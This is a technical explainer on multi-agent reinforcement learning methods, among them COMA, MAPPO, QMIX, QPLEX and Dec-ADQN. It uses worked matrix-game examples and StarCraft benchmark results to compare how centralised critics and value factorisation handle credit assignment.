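The first term rewards the model for giving high probability to the actions that agent j took. The second, with a small weight λ, rewards entropy H, which keeps the model from becoming too certain too soon. In the speaker and listener task, agents with inferred policies succeeded as often as agents that knew the true ones and learned at about the same speed, even though the speaker's model of the listener was rather inaccurate.

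The option removes the need to share policies but not data, because fitting the model requires agent j's observations and actions. The company that builds robots for two rival clients could therefore use MADDPG as it stands, with one critic for each client's reward. Two companies that refused to exchange logs could not use it, even if their robots served the same rescue team. MADDPG can run on conflicting rewards, but the clients may not like the result, which depends on the game rather than the critic.

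### From difference rewards to COMA

With a shared reward, all MADDPG critics learn to predict the same team return, and none isolates an individual agent's contribution. Foerster and colleagues developed counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) at about the same time to solve this credit assignment problem.

COMA builds on difference rewards, an idea from Wolpert and Tumer. Agent i learns from

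Dᵢ = r(s, **a**) − r(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

where cᵢ is a default action, such as standing still, and **a**₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. The subtracted term is what the team would have earned if agent i had done the default thing. It does not depend on the agent's real action, so any change of action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount. Much of the noise from the other agents cancels out.

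Difference rewards have two practical drawbacks. Someone has to choose the default action, and the trainer has to run an extra simulation for each agent at each step. StarCraft does not allow this, because its random events cannot be replayed exactly. COMA replaces the extra simulations with a centralised critic, which can estimate the return for actions that no one took. It replaces the default action with an average over the agent's own policy. The result is the counterfactual advantage:

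Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, aᵢ′))

The sum runs over every action aᵢ′ that agent i could have taken, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. The advantage is positive if the agent's action was better than its usual behaviour in the same situation.

The climbing game from the previous section shows the difference this makes. Suppose that both agents choose uniformly at random and happen to play bottom and centre, which pays 0. The average over all nine cells is −31/9, or about −3.4. An ordinary advantage, Q − V, is therefore +3.4 for both agents, and both become more likely to repeat what they did. COMA treats them differently:

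- With the column agent at centre, the three rows pay −30, 7 and 0, an average of about −7.7. The row agent's advantage is 0 − (−7.7) = +7.7, since it avoided the −30.
- With the row agent at bottom, the three columns pay 0, 0 and 5, an average of about 1.7. The column agent's advantage is 0 − 1.7 = −1.7, since it could have had 5.

The shared reward is the same 0 for both, but the row agent's action becomes more probable and the column agent's less.

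Subtracting the average does not bias the gradient. Call the subtracted sum b. It depends on the state and on the other agents' actions but not on the action that agent i took, so its average effect on agent i's gradient is

Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) b = b Σ ∇πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = b ∇ Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π ∇ log π = ∇π. The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Wolpert and Tumer had already proposed a utility of the same form, the "aristocrat utility", but it caused trouble for value-based methods because the utility and the policy depended on each other. Policy gradient methods avoid this problem because the subtracted term contributes zero to the gradient on average, whatever the policy is.

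The same proof applies to COMA, whose baseline term averages to zero and so reduces noise without changing the direction in which the agents learn on average. In the climbing game, the row agent's counterfactual advantages, averaged over its partner's random choices, are −2.9 for top, −2.2 for middle and +5.1 for bottom, so the agent still moves away from top, the action that could yield a reward of 11.

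COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each action of agent i, so one pass through the network gives every value in the formula. A network with one output per joint action would be impractically large for a big team.

### COMA in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles against the game's built-in opponent, with one agent per unit. They cut each unit's field of view to its firing range and removed the command that walks a unit to its target before it attacks. These changes made the task much harder. With a simple hand-coded rule, in which units run into range and concentrate fire on one enemy at a time, the team won 98% of five-marine battles with full view but only 66% with the restricted view.

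All agents received the same reward, equal to the damage dealt minus half the damage taken, plus bonuses for kills and victories. The comparison methods removed parts of COMA one at a time. Two used local critics, one estimating V and the other Q, from a single agent's history. Another two used a centralised critic without the counterfactual term. Of these, "central V" learned only state values, while "central Q − V" used the ordinary advantage. The table gives each method's win rate (%) near the end of training, averaged over 35 runs.

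| Units on each side | Local V | Local Q | Central V | Central Q − V | COMA | Hand-coded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The local Q critic and central Q − V both subtract an average value from Q, so comparing them tests centralisation fairly directly. Moving from the local critic to the central one added 13 to 27 percentage points. Replacing the ordinary advantage with the counterfactual one added another 4 to 10. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from the central critic rather than from COMA's counterfactual term. The comparison is imperfect because the local critics shared most of their network with the actors, while the central critics had separate networks.

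COMA did not beat the hand-coded rule in the battle with mixed units. Foerster and colleagues compared their best single run on each map with published results for central controllers, which had full view and the attack command. COMA's best run won 95% of battles with five marines, while two of these controllers won 99% and 100%. With mixed units, COMA won 65%, while the controllers won 61% and 90%. The researchers thought that, in larger battles, exploration limited them more than the size of the central critic did.

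Unlike MADDPG, COMA needs a shared reward. Its single critic estimates the team return, and COMA uses it to estimate how that return would have differed if one agent had acted differently.

### MAPPO

Multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, is simpler than either. In Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, it is IPPO with more information in the critic. The actor's clipped objective is the same as in IPPO, except that the advantage A comes from a centralised critic:

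min( ρᵢ A, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

As before, ρᵢ is the new probability of the agent's action divided by the old one. The errors behind A have the form r + γ V(**h**′) − V(**h**), where IPPO would use a local critic Vᵢ(hᵢ). Yu and colleagues also add a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore. The critic minimises

max[ (V − R)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − R)² ]

where R is the return that followed and V_old is the estimate before the update. Clipping works here as it does for the actor: once the estimate has moved by ε, moving it further towards R no longer reduces the loss.

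When enemies approach a StarCraft unit from outside its field of view, a local critic's estimate does not include them, so the damage that follows counts against the unit's last action. A critic with the full state has already lowered its estimate, so the damage counts less against that action. Yu and colleagues hope to reduce this kind of noise with a more accurate critic. However, MAPPO has no counterfactual term and does not separate one agent's contribution from another's.

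Yu and colleagues tried several inputs to the critic on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a later collection of StarCraft II battles, and found that more information did not always help. Joining all the agents' observations worked poorly, especially with many agents, because the input became very large. The game's own summary of the state worked better but left out details such as which actions a unit could take. Combining that summary with the observation of the agent being trained worked well, and removing duplicated information helped further on a few maps.

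The other settings that mattered mostly limit how fast policies change. Yu and colleagues recommend training on each batch of data no more than 10 times in difficult tasks, keeping ε below 0.2 and not splitting the batch. Using the whole batch gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps. They suspect that slower changes reduce non-stationarity, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspected clipping does in IPPO.

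Yu and colleagues apply MAPPO and IPPO only to tasks where agents share a reward, and in most of these tasks the agents also share networks. The clipped formula doesn't require a shared reward, but a single critic predicts only one return, so agents with different rewards would need separate critics, as in MADDPG, or at least separate outputs.

### Critics that know the state but not the history

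A simulator can usually supply the true state, which is shorter than the agents' combined histories and easier to learn from. MADDPG and COMA popularised giving the critic the state instead of the histories. Lyu and colleagues show that this can make the gradient wrong. COMA's convergence proof treats the joint policy as a function of the state, although the agents choose their actions from their histories. Lyu and colleagues point out that the proof holds only if the environment is fully observable.

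Their example is Dec-Tiger, a standard Dec-POMDP. Two agents stand in front of two doors, one of which hides a tiger. On each step, each agent can listen or open a door, and the episode ends when either agent opens one. If both open the safe door, the team gets a reward of 20. If both open the tiger's door, it gets −50, and if they open different doors, it gets −100. When both listen, the team gets −2, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 85%.

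Suppose that both agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer, choosing at random if they have heard one sound from each side. Each picks the safe door with probability 0.85, so opening is worth

0.7225 × 20 + 0.0225 × (−50) + 0.255 × (−100) = −12.175

At the start, two rounds of listening are still to come, so the true value of listening is −2 − 2 − 12.175 = −16.175. A critic that receives only the tiger's position cannot tell how often the agents have already listened. Under these policies, two steps in three are listening steps. The critic therefore learns a value Q for listening as if the agents would listen again with probability 2/3 each time:

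Q = −2 + ⅔ Q + ⅓ × (−12.175), which gives Q = −18.175

At the start, the error is only 2. But suppose both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. They are now almost certain where it is, and opening the right-hand door is worth 19.93 on average. Listening once more first has a true value of about 17.9, but the critic's estimate is still −18.175. By symmetry, the estimate is the same whichever door hides the tiger, so averaging over the tiger's position cannot correct it.

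According to Amato, the agents would probably learn to open a door without listening first. Listening helps by changing what the agents know, but it does not change the state, so the critic gives it no credit.

The general proof rests on two histories that give the same probabilities for the state but lead to different behaviour. In Dec-Tiger, agents that have heard nothing and agents that have each heard one sound from each side both consider the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. The first pair has two rounds of listening ahead, so listening now is worth −16.175. The second pair would open a door after listening once more, so listening is worth −14.175. An average over the state alone would be the same for both pairs, so it cannot match both values.

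The repair is to give the critic both the history and the state. Baisero (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, introduced it for single agents, and Lyu and colleagues extended it to teams. Averaging this critic's values over the states that are possible given the history recovers the correct value:

Q(**h**, **a**) = E[ Q(**h**, s, **a**) ], averaged over s given **h**

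The gradient is therefore correct on average. In theory it is also noisier than the gradient from a history-only critic, because the state varies even when the history is the same. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the critic that also sees the state was still often the best choice, apparently because the state makes the values easier to learn.

Critics that use only the state still do well on many popular benchmarks. When Lyu and colleagues ran COMA with different critics on SMAC, the state-based one did best on most maps. Units in SMAC can usually act well on what they currently observe, because distant enemies rarely affect their best action. They have little need to gather and remember information, so the critic loses little by ignoring histories. The bias even helped in a task where two agents push a heavy box. Agents with a state-based critic found the distant target worth 100, while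 those with unbiased local or central critics settled for a nearby one worth 10. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a lucky exception and advise against state-only critics where agents have to gather information.

Sources disagree about whether MAPPO has the same flaw. Amato classes its critic as state-based, while Lyu and colleagues cite it as an example of a critic with both inputs. The answer seems to depend on whether the critic is recurrent. The recurrent critic that Yu and colleagues describe has a memory of earlier inputs, which can include the agent's own observations. A critic without that memory receives only the current state and observation.

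### Which methods are still in use

At the end of 2024, Amato described MADDPG as no longer widely used, although many later methods had adopted its centralised critic. He said much the same of COMA, which newer methods tend to outperform. MAPPO remained very popular and performed very well on the standard benchmarks, usually about as well as IPPO. One successor, HAPPO, gives each agent its own network and updates the agents one at a time. In fully observable tasks, these updates provably never lower the team's return, but the agents must still train together because they take turns updating.

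## Value factorisation: VDN, QMIX and their successors

Value factorisation is the other main form of CTDE. As in independent Q-learning, each agent has an action value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) that depends only on its own history and action, and it picks the action with the highest value, so it needs no separate actor. Training, however, combines the agents' values into one team value, Q_tot(**h**, **a**), and adjusts them together until Q_tot predicts the team's return.

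### The individual-global-max condition

Agents that choose separately must still end up with a good joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, called this requirement the individual-global-max condition, or IGM:

argmax Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

Here "argmax" means the action with the highest value. The left side is the joint action with the highest team value, and the right side lists the action each agent picks using its own values.

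The IGM condition also reduces the computation needed for training. The Q-learning target includes a maximum over the next joint actions. Under IGM, the algorithm can find this maximum by taking each agent's best action separately instead of comparing every combination.

IGM only requires the agents' choices to agree with Q_tot. If Q_tot is wrong, the agents will agree on a bad joint action.

### VDN

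The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to add the values up. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced this method, known as VDN:

Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Each agent's action affects only its own term, so the agents maximise the sum by each maximising their own term. VDN compares the sum with a target based on the shared reward and passes the error back to every agent's network. No agent has its own reward. Qᵢ is agent i's part of the sum and need not equal any expected return.

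In independent Q-learning, each agent's value has to account for the whole team reward, including the part its partners earned out of its sight, whereas in VDN only the sum of the agents' values has to account for it. Sunehag and colleagues illustrate this with a task called Fetch, in which two agents carry items across a small maze. The team gets 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, whichever agent makes it. After training, each agent's value mostly rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries, which shows that training had roughly matched rewards to the agents that earned them.

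"Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" compared several versions of VDN with independent learners and a central controller on seven two-player tasks, with ten runs each. VDN did much better than both. The central controller had a "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, the second agent's exploration mostly gets in its way, so the second learns to do nothing. VDN also produced a lazy agent on a Fetch map with a single corridor, unless the two agents shared a network.

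### QMIX

A sum is more restrictive than IGM requires. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced it with any function that never decreases when one agent's value increases:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

This is enough because no joint action can have a higher Q_tot than the one in which every agent takes its own best action. Any other joint action can be reached from that one by changing the agents' actions one at a time. Each change lowers that agent's Qᵢ or leaves it unchanged, so it cannot raise Q_tot.

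QMIX has three kinds of network:

- **Agent networks.** Each agent has a recurrent network that receives its current observation and last action and outputs a value Qᵢ for every available action.
- **A mixing network.** It takes the values of the chosen actions, one per agent, and outputs Q_tot. All its weights are zero or positive, which enforces the condition above. Its biases can have either sign. A network of this kind can approximate any monotonic function as closely as desired.
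- **Hypernetworks.** These are networks that output the weights and biases of another network, here the mixing network. Their input is the true state s, and they take the absolute value of each weight to keep it from being negative.

The hypernetworks let the mixing weights depend on the state in any way, so one agent's value can count for a lot in one situation and very little in another. If the state went directly into the mixing network instead, Q_tot could never fall as a state variable, such as an enemy's health, increased.

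Training minimises

L = Σ ( y − Q_tot(**h**, **a**, s) )², with y = r + γ max Q_tot⁻(**h**′, **a**′, s′)

The sum is over a batch of transitions from the replay memory, and the minus sign marks an older copy of the networks, as in MADDPG. MADDPG computes a separate target for each agent, using that agent's own reward rᵢ. QMIX computes a single target y for the whole team, using the shared reward r, so there is no obvious choice of r if agents have different rewards.

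The loss also determines how agents share the credit. Its gradient with respect to agent i's value is

−2 ( y − Q_tot ) ∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ

Each agent receives the shared error multiplied by how strongly Q_tot currently depends on that agent's own value. In VDN that factor is always 1. In QMIX it might be 1.5 for a unit in the middle of a fight and 0.1 for one far away, so the first unit would receive a correction fifteen times as large. Training sends the error back through every agent's network and therefore needs access to the networks themselves, whereas MADDPG can use records of the other agents' observations and actions. After training, the developer can delete the mixing network and the hypernetworks, and each agent keeps only its own Qᵢ.

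### The two-step game

Rashid and colleagues built a small game to show what QMIX gains over a sum. In the first step, only agent 1's action matters. If it chooses A, the team gets 7 in the second step whatever the agents do. If it chooses B, the second step pays as follows:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 1 | 8 |

The agents earn the most, 8, if agent 1 chooses B in the first step and both agents choose B in the second. Rashid and colleagues trained both methods for 5,000 episodes with completely random actions, so that neither could fail for lack of exploration. The next table compares the learned values with the correct ones, with their discount factor of 0.99. The middle four columns are for the second step when agent 1 chose B in the first.

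| | First step: A | First step: B | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.93 | 7.92 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| VDN | 6.94 | 6.35 | −1.87 | 2.31 | 2.33 | 6.51 |
| QMIX | 6.93 | 7.92 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

In the second step, VDN correctly gives its highest value to both agents playing B, but it estimates that value at 6.51 instead of 8. Agent 1 therefore chooses A in the first step, and the team gets 7. The error arises because VDN sums the agents' values, so agent 2's switch from A to B must add the same amount whatever agent 1 plays. In the actual payoffs, that switch adds 1 if agent 1 plays A and 7 if agent 1 plays B. The best additive fit to the payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8, measured by squared error, is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, which is roughly what VDN learned.

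A monotonic function only needs the switch to help in both cases. Suppose each agent gives A the value 0 and B the value 1, and let x be the total. The function

Q_tot = x + 6 max(0, x − 1)

then yields 0, 1, 1 and 8 exactly, with no negative weights.

### The StarCraft II experiments

The main test used six StarCraft II battles between equal armies, with one agent per unit and 20 training runs per method. Three maps had only marines (3, 5 or 8 on each side). The other three had stalkers and zealots, and one of these also had a colossus. The shared reward was the damage dealt, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for killing every enemy.

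Independent Q-learning did not learn to win consistently on any of the six maps, and its training was very unstable. VDN did better on all of them. It won most of its battles with 5 or 8 marines and matched QMIX with 8, where a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy won almost every time. QMIX was the strongest method overall. Its lead was largest on the two biggest maps with mixed unit types, where VDN did worse than the simple rule. QMIX's zealots learned to block the enemy's zealots while the stalkers, which are vulnerable to zealots, fired from a safe distance. On the smallest mixed map, VDN's units attacked regardless of their position or which enemies they faced.

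Rashid and colleagues then tested which parts of QMIX mattered by removing them. In one version, the mixing weights no longer depended on the state. Another kept the state-dependent weights but reduced the mixing to a weighted sum. The weighted sum was enough with three marines on each side, but good results with mixed armies required both the state and non-linear mixing. Non-linear mixing without the state was at best slightly better than VDN. The two-step game shows that a sum can be too restrictive, but much of QMIX's advantage in StarCraft depended on state information, which VDN does not use.

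### What monotonic mixing cannot represent

QMIX cannot represent a task exactly if an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment. Son and colleagues use this game as an example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

An agent does best with A if its partner plays A, but A is its worst choice if its partner plays B or C. Monotonic mixing cannot represent this, because it keeps the agent's actions in the same order of value whatever the partner does. The climbing game poses the same problem. An agent can still respond to its partner's earlier actions if it observed them, because its values depend on its history, which includes those observations.

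Son and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on this game with random exploration. Under both methods, the agents ended up choosing B or C, for a payoff of 0. QMIX learned a value of about −8.1 for each of the five joint actions that include A, close to their average payoff of −8, and about 0 for each of the other four.

The restriction does not fully explain this result, because QMIX could represent a better solution that training did not reach. The squared errors of QMIX's solution add up to about 16² + 4 × 4² = 320. A monotonic function that gives 8 to the best joint action and −6 to the other eight would have a lower total, 8 × 6² = 288, and would choose correctly. Training may have missed this solution because, against a random partner at the start, A averages −5.3 and B averages −4.

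In other games, even the best possible fit ranks the wrong joint action highest. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, made the game harder by raising the payoff to 6 when both agents play B or both play C. The smallest total error for a fit that ranks A, A highest is now 486, while a fit that ranks B, B highest can reach 344. Even perfect training on random data would therefore lead QMIX away from the payoff of 8 for A, A.

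Three methods try to remove this limitation in different ways.

#### QTRAN

QTRAN trains an unrestricted network Q(**h**, **a**) to estimate the true team value. Alongside it, the program learns individual values Qᵢ and a correction V(**h**) that does not depend on the actions. Their sum does not have to equal the true value everywhere. It only has to satisfy

Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + V(**h**) = Q(**h**, **a**) if every agent takes its own best action
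Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + V(**h**) ≥ Q(**h**, **a**) otherwise

The left side is highest when every agent takes its own best action, and there it equals the true value. For any other joint action, the true value is at most the left side, so it can't exceed that maximum. The agents' own choices therefore form the best joint action. In the game above, QTRAN learned a sum of 8.00 for A, A and 6.13 for A, B. The second number is far from the true −12, but this doesn't change the agents' choices because it is still below 8.

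Meeting these conditions exactly would mean checking every joint action. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this takes too much computation to be practical, so QTRAN uses penalty terms that push the networks towards the conditions without guaranteeing them. Son and colleagues tested it in a predator-prey task where the team earns 1 when two or more predators catch a prey together and loses up to 1.5 when one catches it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. The basic version of QTRAN coped with a penalty of 1 but never reached a positive reward with 1.5. A variant with a stricter condition was still improving when training ended. In larger tasks, QTRAN's penalty terms seem too weak. It came last among the Q-learning methods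 that Wang and colleagues compared on 17 StarCraft II maps.

Amato notes that QTRAN's proofs establish only that its solutions satisfy IGM. Some readers have gone further and concluded that QTRAN can represent every team value that satisfies the condition.

#### Weighted QMIX

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, keep the monotonic mixing but change the loss. They argue that QMIX fails because its loss gives errors on every joint action equal weight, when only the value of the best one has to be right. They illustrate this with Son and colleagues' original game, where the calculations above do not support the argument, but it does hold for the harder version. Their solution is to multiply the squared error by a factor α < 1 for every joint action except the best.

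In the harder game with α = 0.25, the correct fit, which ranks A, A highest, has a weighted error of 0.25 × 486 = 121.5. A fit that ranks B, B highest now has a larger error, at least 180, because it gets the most heavily weighted payoff wrong.

Because the best joint action is unknown during training, one version of the method gives full weight when Q_tot is below its target and weight α when Q_tot is above it. This resembles hysteretic Q-learning, which also learns more from outcomes that are better than expected than from those that are worse. Rashid and colleagues proved that both weightings recover the best joint action if α is small enough, the agents observe the full state and the values are fitted exactly.

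Weighted QMIX also has to train a second, unrestricted network that estimates the true team value. The targets come from this network because the weighted Q_tot is deliberately inaccurate for most joint actions. In a predator-prey task with eight agents, where a lone attempt to catch a prey carried a penalty of 2, QMIX never achieved a positive return. Weighted QMIX solved the task, and faster than QTRAN. It also performed much better than QMIX with long periods of exploration in StarCraft, but it failed on a difficult map called "corridor", where QMIX won some battles. A different design for the second network improved that result considerably. On Wang and colleagues' 17 maps, Weighted QMIX did about as well as QMIX overall.

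#### QPLEX

QPLEX builds IGM into the network without requiring Q_tot to be monotonic. It splits each agent's value into two parts: Vᵢ, the value of the agent's best action, and the advantage Aᵢ = Qᵢ − Vᵢ, which is zero for that action and zero or negative for the rest. Leaving out a step that rescales the values using central information, the team value is

Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = Σ Vᵢ(hᵢ) + Σ λᵢ(**h**, **a**) Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), with every λᵢ > 0

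The second sum is zero if all agents take their best actions and zero or negative otherwise, so no other joint action can be better. Because the weights λᵢ depend on the whole joint action, QPLEX can set a separate deduction for each combination. In Son and colleagues' game, if the Vᵢ add up to 8 and actions B and C each have an advantage of −1, a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12 for A, B, and two weights of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0 for B, B. Wang and colleagues prove that, with large enough networks, QPLEX can represent every team value that satisfies IGM.

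Wang and colleagues tested QPLEX on 17 StarCraft maps, with six runs each, and its median win rate averaged at least 10 percentage points above the other methods'. At its peak it was the best method on eight maps, and it fell behind on two. However, QPLEX does not always learn the values it can represent, and it failed in the eight-agent predator-prey task that Weighted QMIX solved. Larger networks for the weights λᵢ sped up learning in the matrix game, but Wang and colleagues used a small one in StarCraft because complex networks are harder to train.

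### Removing the constraint

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, allowed QMIX's mixing weights to be negative, so nothing in the network enforces IGM. They still found that the agents' individually highest-valued actions formed the best joint action in two matrix games, one of them Son and colleagues' game with a top payoff of 12. QMIX failed to find it in either game. Most earlier tests on such games had used random exploration, whereas Hu and colleagues let the agents mostly follow their current values.

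Their method also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three hard StarCraft maps and three simulated football tasks, with five runs each. For these tasks they added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and changed the training target, so the gain may not come only from dropping the constraint.

Their explanation is that mostly greedy exploration makes the wrong solutions unstable. They claim to prove, for games with a single state, that any solution that fits every payoff but violates IGM is a saddle point, from which training moves away. This cannot be correct as stated. The loss in the proof is a weighted sum of squares, which is never negative, so a solution that fits every payoff has zero loss and is a minimum. The experiments still suggest that the constraint is often unnecessary, but the reason is unclear.

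### Decentralized Asymmetric DQN

Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues (2026) drop factorisation in *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN*. They object that the individual values in VDN, QMIX and QPLEX are parts of a mixing formula and mean little by themselves. A Qᵢ of 3 does not mean that agent i, or the team, can expect a return of 3. They also note that IGM keeps the agents' choices consistent with the team value but does not show what training converges to.

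Their method, Dec-ADQN, trains a central network U(**h**, s, **a**), which receives all histories, the state and the joint action. Its target is

y = r + γ U(**h**′, s′, **a**′)

where **a**′ contains each agent's best next action according to its own Qᵢ. The program then trains every Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) separately to predict the same y. No formula connects the individual values to one another. If the agents' policies stay fixed and training is exact, each value converges to

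Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ U(**h**, s, **a**) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

This is the team's expected return given agent i's history and action, averaged over the hidden state and the other agents' histories and actions. The reward r is still the team's, so Dec-ADQN depends on a shared reward as much as QMIX does.

Bhati and colleagues prove that an idealised version of Dec-ADQN, in which one agent at a time improves its policy, never lowers the team's return and ends at a "person-by-person optimal" policy, which is a Nash equilibrium under the shared reward. This guarantee is weak for games like Son and colleagues', where B, B is such an equilibrium but has a payoff of 0. A one-step game has no future value, so the target y equals the reward r and each agent's update is the same as in independent Q-learning. Central training can therefore help Dec-ADQN only through its estimate of future value.

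Later consequences matter a good deal in OvercookedV2, a simulated kitchen in which agents prepare and deliver soups and see only a small area around themselves. Bhati and colleagues compared Dec-ADQN with independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on five kitchen layouts, with five runs per method. In two layouts the agents can work mostly on their own, and every method except QMIX did well. In the other three they have to share narrow paths or pass ingredients to each other, and Dec-ADQN did best. In one of these three, the most efficient strategy is to pass ingredients over a counter. Agents trained with Dec-ADQN learned to do this in some runs and walked around the counter in others. VDN was the only other method whose agents delivered any soup there, and they always walked around.

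The results were less favourable in SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, where Dec-ADQN was roughly level with the factorisation methods on most maps. Independent Q-learning did well on the marine-only maps, even against a larger enemy force, in contrast to its failures in the original QMIX experiments. On two maps that randomise unit types and starting positions in every episode, Dec-ADQN did worse than the factorisation methods. Bhati and colleagues suspect that each Qᵢ has to average over too many situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Dec-ADQN improved when they fixed the unit types or the starting positions, which fits this explanation, but they acknowledge that less randomness might help the other methods too.

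## Does centralised training win when the reward is shared?

When one developer trains a team that shares a reward, it can use every agent's information, which seems likely to help. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier papers had credited centralised critics with better cooperation and more stable training without proving either claim or testing it directly.

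### The same gradient with more noise

Their first theorem compares two teams with the same kind of actors. One team has a centralised critic Q(**h**, **a**), and in the other each agent i has a local critic Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ). If the critics finish learning, each local critic ends up as an average of the centralised one:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(**h**, **a**) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

The average is over the other agents' histories and actions. Each actor update multiplies the critic's value by ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which depends only on agent i's own history and action. It therefore makes no difference on average whether the averaging happens before or after the multiplication:

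E[ Q(**h**, **a**) ∇ log πᵢ ] = E[ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ ]

The centralised critic distinguishes situations that look identical to agent i, but that agent's actor has to behave the same way in all of them, so the extra detail averages out.

The second theorem concerns the noise in individual updates. Take one weight of the actor and let g be its component of ∇ log πᵢ. The usual decomposition of a variance gives

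Var(g Q) = Var(g Qᵢ) + E[ g² Var(Q | hᵢ, aᵢ) ]

The last term is never negative, so updates from the centralised critic are at least as noisy as those from the local one.

Lyu and colleagues use a breakfast game to show how a centralised critic can add variance. One agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. The reward is 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for the other two combinations. If the second agent chooses at random, a local critic assigns cereal a value of 1.5. The centralised critic assigns it 3 when the partner picks milk and 0 when it picks vodka, so the average is still 1.5 but the variance is 2.25. Both critics lead the first agent towards cereal, but the centralised critic's updates vary more. Hidden observations have a similar effect. Suppose an agent receives a reward of r if its action matches a random signal that only its partner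 sees, and −r otherwise. The local critic's value is always 0, while the centralised critic's is r or −r, with a variance of r².

These results also explain why agents with a centralised critic still fail in the climbing game. The critic quickly learns that the reward for top and left is 11, but the row agent's updates for top still average −6.3 when its partner acts at random. In 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that both kinds of critic led the agents to a poor equilibrium, while a central controller always reached the reward of 11.

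Real training does not meet the theorems' conditions. The theorems require both critics to have learned the true values of the current policies, so the actors would have to change very little while the critics learn. The proofs also assume that agents remember a fixed number of past steps and that both critics use histories. They do not cover critics that use only the state, which can bias the gradient.

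Relaxing the first condition favours the centralised critic. In the breakfast game, it needs only a few samples of each combination because the payoffs are not random. A local critic is trained on a mixture of 3s and 0s and needs many samples to settle on 1.5. If the partner then chooses vodka more often, 1.5 is out of date, but the centralised critic's 3 and 0 are still correct. Lyu and colleagues therefore expect a centralised critic to give more accurate values but noisier updates, and they expect neither type to win in general.

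The variance theorem also doesn't apply directly to MAPPO and IPPO. Both calculate advantages largely from rewards the team actually received, so a better-informed critic can reduce noise, as in the earlier example of enemies outside a unit's view.

### Tests with only the critic changed

Lyu and colleagues compared centralised and local critics on a wide range of tasks, mostly with 20 runs per method. Results were similar on most of them, including predator-prey, box pushing and StarCraft battles. Where results differed, the local critics were usually more reliable.

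In Dec-Tiger, the two-door task from the section on centralised critics, agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened a door they had settled on in advance. This earns (20 − 50) / 2 = −15 on average, slightly better than the −16.175 from listening twice and then guessing when the sounds conflict. Better plans require both agents to wait for clear evidence and then open the same door together, which is difficult while noisy updates keep changing their policies. In a maze-cleaning task, the best plan sends the agents down two separate paths, but agents with a centralised critic both took the longer one.

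The clearest test of noise from hidden observations was a task in which agents have to catch a moving target at the same time. The centralised critic fell further behind the local critics as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 squares. On a larger grid, each agent's partners have many more possible histories, and the actor has to average over all of them.

### StarCraft and the rise of PPO

Most head-to-head comparisons use SMAC, a collection of StarCraft II battles fought by teams of 2 to 27 units. They usually score each method by the percentage of test battles it wins.

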